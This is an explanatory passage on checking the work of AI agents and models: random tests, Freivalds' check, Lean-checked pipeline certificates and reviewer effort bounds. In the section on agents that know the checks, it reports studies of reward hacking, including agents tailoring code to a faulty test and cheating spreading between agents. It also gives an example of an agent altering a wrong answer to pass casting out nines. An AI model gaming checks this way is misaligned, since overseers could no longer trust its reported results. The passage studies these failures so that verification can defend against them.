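Asking one model the same question repeatedly may show only that it is consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined questions on which GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, and found that both had answered with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions.

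A second model can also cross-examine the first. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to difficult science questions and accepted 67% of the right answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval there was no evidence that an answer was right.

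### Agents that know the checks

An agent that knows how a checker works can produce a wrong result that passes. Suppose it multiplies 4,827 by 6,593 and gets 31,824,421, which is 10 too high. This answer fails casting out nines. If the agent changes the last digit to 0, the answer passes, although it is still 9 too high. The check catches eight in nine errors when they are evenly spread, but that rate doesn't apply when an agent adjusts its answers to pass.

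Training can have the same effect. If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its result, they reward undetected errors as much as correct answers. The checker's coverage may then be much lower for the trained model than it was when measured before training. People and agents can cause the same problem by tuning a program against a fixed test, as happened with the matrix competition entries that recognised their test inputs.

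Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how often agents break an explicit rule to pass a check. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna. The table combines results from several experiments with that model.

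| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Agents can still learn a way to pass from another agent's cheat after the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway.

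The faulty test raises a false alarm on every program that doesn't cheat. False alarms waste time, and they can also give agents a reason to look for another way to pass the check.

The rates varied widely between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had access to an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and tested only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

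In Vaid's tests, cheating could carry over to a new task. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each stage of a long run may therefore reduce cheating, though Vaid tested only one handover.

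### Fresh tests, hidden tests and outside data

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, but none of the 17 experiments tested this. Some did test warnings, in which an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. It is therefore much better to catch a bad result before the system accepts it.

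Hidden tests can lose their value over time because an agent with many attempts can learn from the verdicts what the tests cover. Fresh random tests such as Freivalds' check avoid this problem, as long as the agent commits to its answer before the test is chosen.

A reviewer can mix random tests with other questions, such as follow-ups on anything suspicious. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that the guarantee still holds if every round has a fixed chance of using a fresh random test. Suppose such a test catches a false claim half the time and the reviewer uses it with probability 20% in each round. Each correctly executed round then catches the claim with probability at least 10%, however the agent adapts its answers.

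Random tests confirm only the relation they test, so they can't catch wrong inputs. Catching those requires comparing the inputs with outside data, such as a bank statement or the user's original request, stored where the agent can't change it.

### Certificates for a whole pipeline

Checks on separate steps leave open whether the steps fit together. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a system that attaches certificates to several stages of a model's work and has Lean check them. It has three main kinds of certificate:

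- An evidence certificate records whether the retrieved documents support each claim in an answer, contradict it, do both or do neither.
- A wording certificate limits how far a rephrased query can move in the numerical space that the system uses to search for documents.
- An action certificate states what must be true before and after each action an agent takes.

The paper also gives a formula for how much the input to a chain of steps can change without altering any decision. Each step has a *margin*, the largest change it tolerates, and a *gain*, the factor by which it can magnify a change. Suppose three steps have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. Dividing each margin by the gains of the earlier steps converts it to a change in the original input. The results are 0.5, 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 1.2/6 = 0.2, so an input change below 0.2 alters no decision. In a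 40-step run where every gain is 1.1, this division shrinks the last step's margin about 41-fold. Lean has so far checked the formula only for two steps.

When part of an answer fails, the system drops that part and keeps the most valuable set of claims that meets all the conditions. In the paper's clinical example, an answer contains a diagnosis, a recommended drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The documents contradict the allergy check's conclusion that the drug was safe, and they don't support the follow-up schedule. The system drops both, along with the drug, because ordering it requires a supported allergy check.

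The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain, so the answer says how often to take a drug that is no longer in it. Each remaining claim meets the stated conditions, but no condition links the dose frequency to the drug. A certified answer can therefore be misleading if the conditions are incomplete.

The guarantees also depend on judgments that come from models or people. The paper lists five assumptions that Lean can't verify:

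- Rephrased queries are correctly sorted into those that keep the original meaning and those that change it.
- The model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim.
- The list of claims fully represents the answer.
- The confidence scores for reasoning steps are not too high.
- Repeated samples are independent.

Even if all five hold, a claim backed by an inaccurate document can receive a valid certificate.

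In a trial on a public set of questions, the evidence check caught every contradiction the researchers had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. If each of 40 independent steps had that false-alarm rate, 93% of clean runs would be wrongly blocked at least once. In a separate trial, the action check blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. It raised no false alarms on legitimate deletions and similar actions.

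### A reviewer with limited effort

Human reviewers also have limited attention. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how many checks a reviewer should make when each extra check lowers the risk of accepting a wrong result but raises the risk of rejecting a correct one.

In its example, a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices modulo 101, and the reviewer applies Freivalds' check with vectors of zeros and ones. The review must accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. The reviewer divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the checks and sometimes makes mistakes. The model also gives an inadequate response to 1% of the requests. The paper's formulas give these bounds:

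| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Four checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. Four would be too few even with a perfect reviewer, because a wrong product would pass all four with probability up to 1/16 (6.25%). Six would create more chances for a mistake and leave less effort for each check.

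The paper assumes the reviewer's error rates rather than measuring them in people, and the result depends heavily on them. If the paper had assumed half the mental load for direct multiplication, that method would also have met both targets.

Drawing the vector entries from all 101 residues would also change the answer, because one check would then miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/101. Under the paper's other assumptions, a single such check would meet both targets, even if it took several times as much computation as one of the five.

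For some tasks, no practical number of random checks is enough. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one. A randomly chosen requirement has a 1% chance of being the violated one. If the reviewer carries out 90% of the checks correctly, 332 random checks must pass before the risk of accepting a bad schedule falls below 5%. A reviewer who made no mistakes could determine whether the schedule is valid by checking each requirement once.
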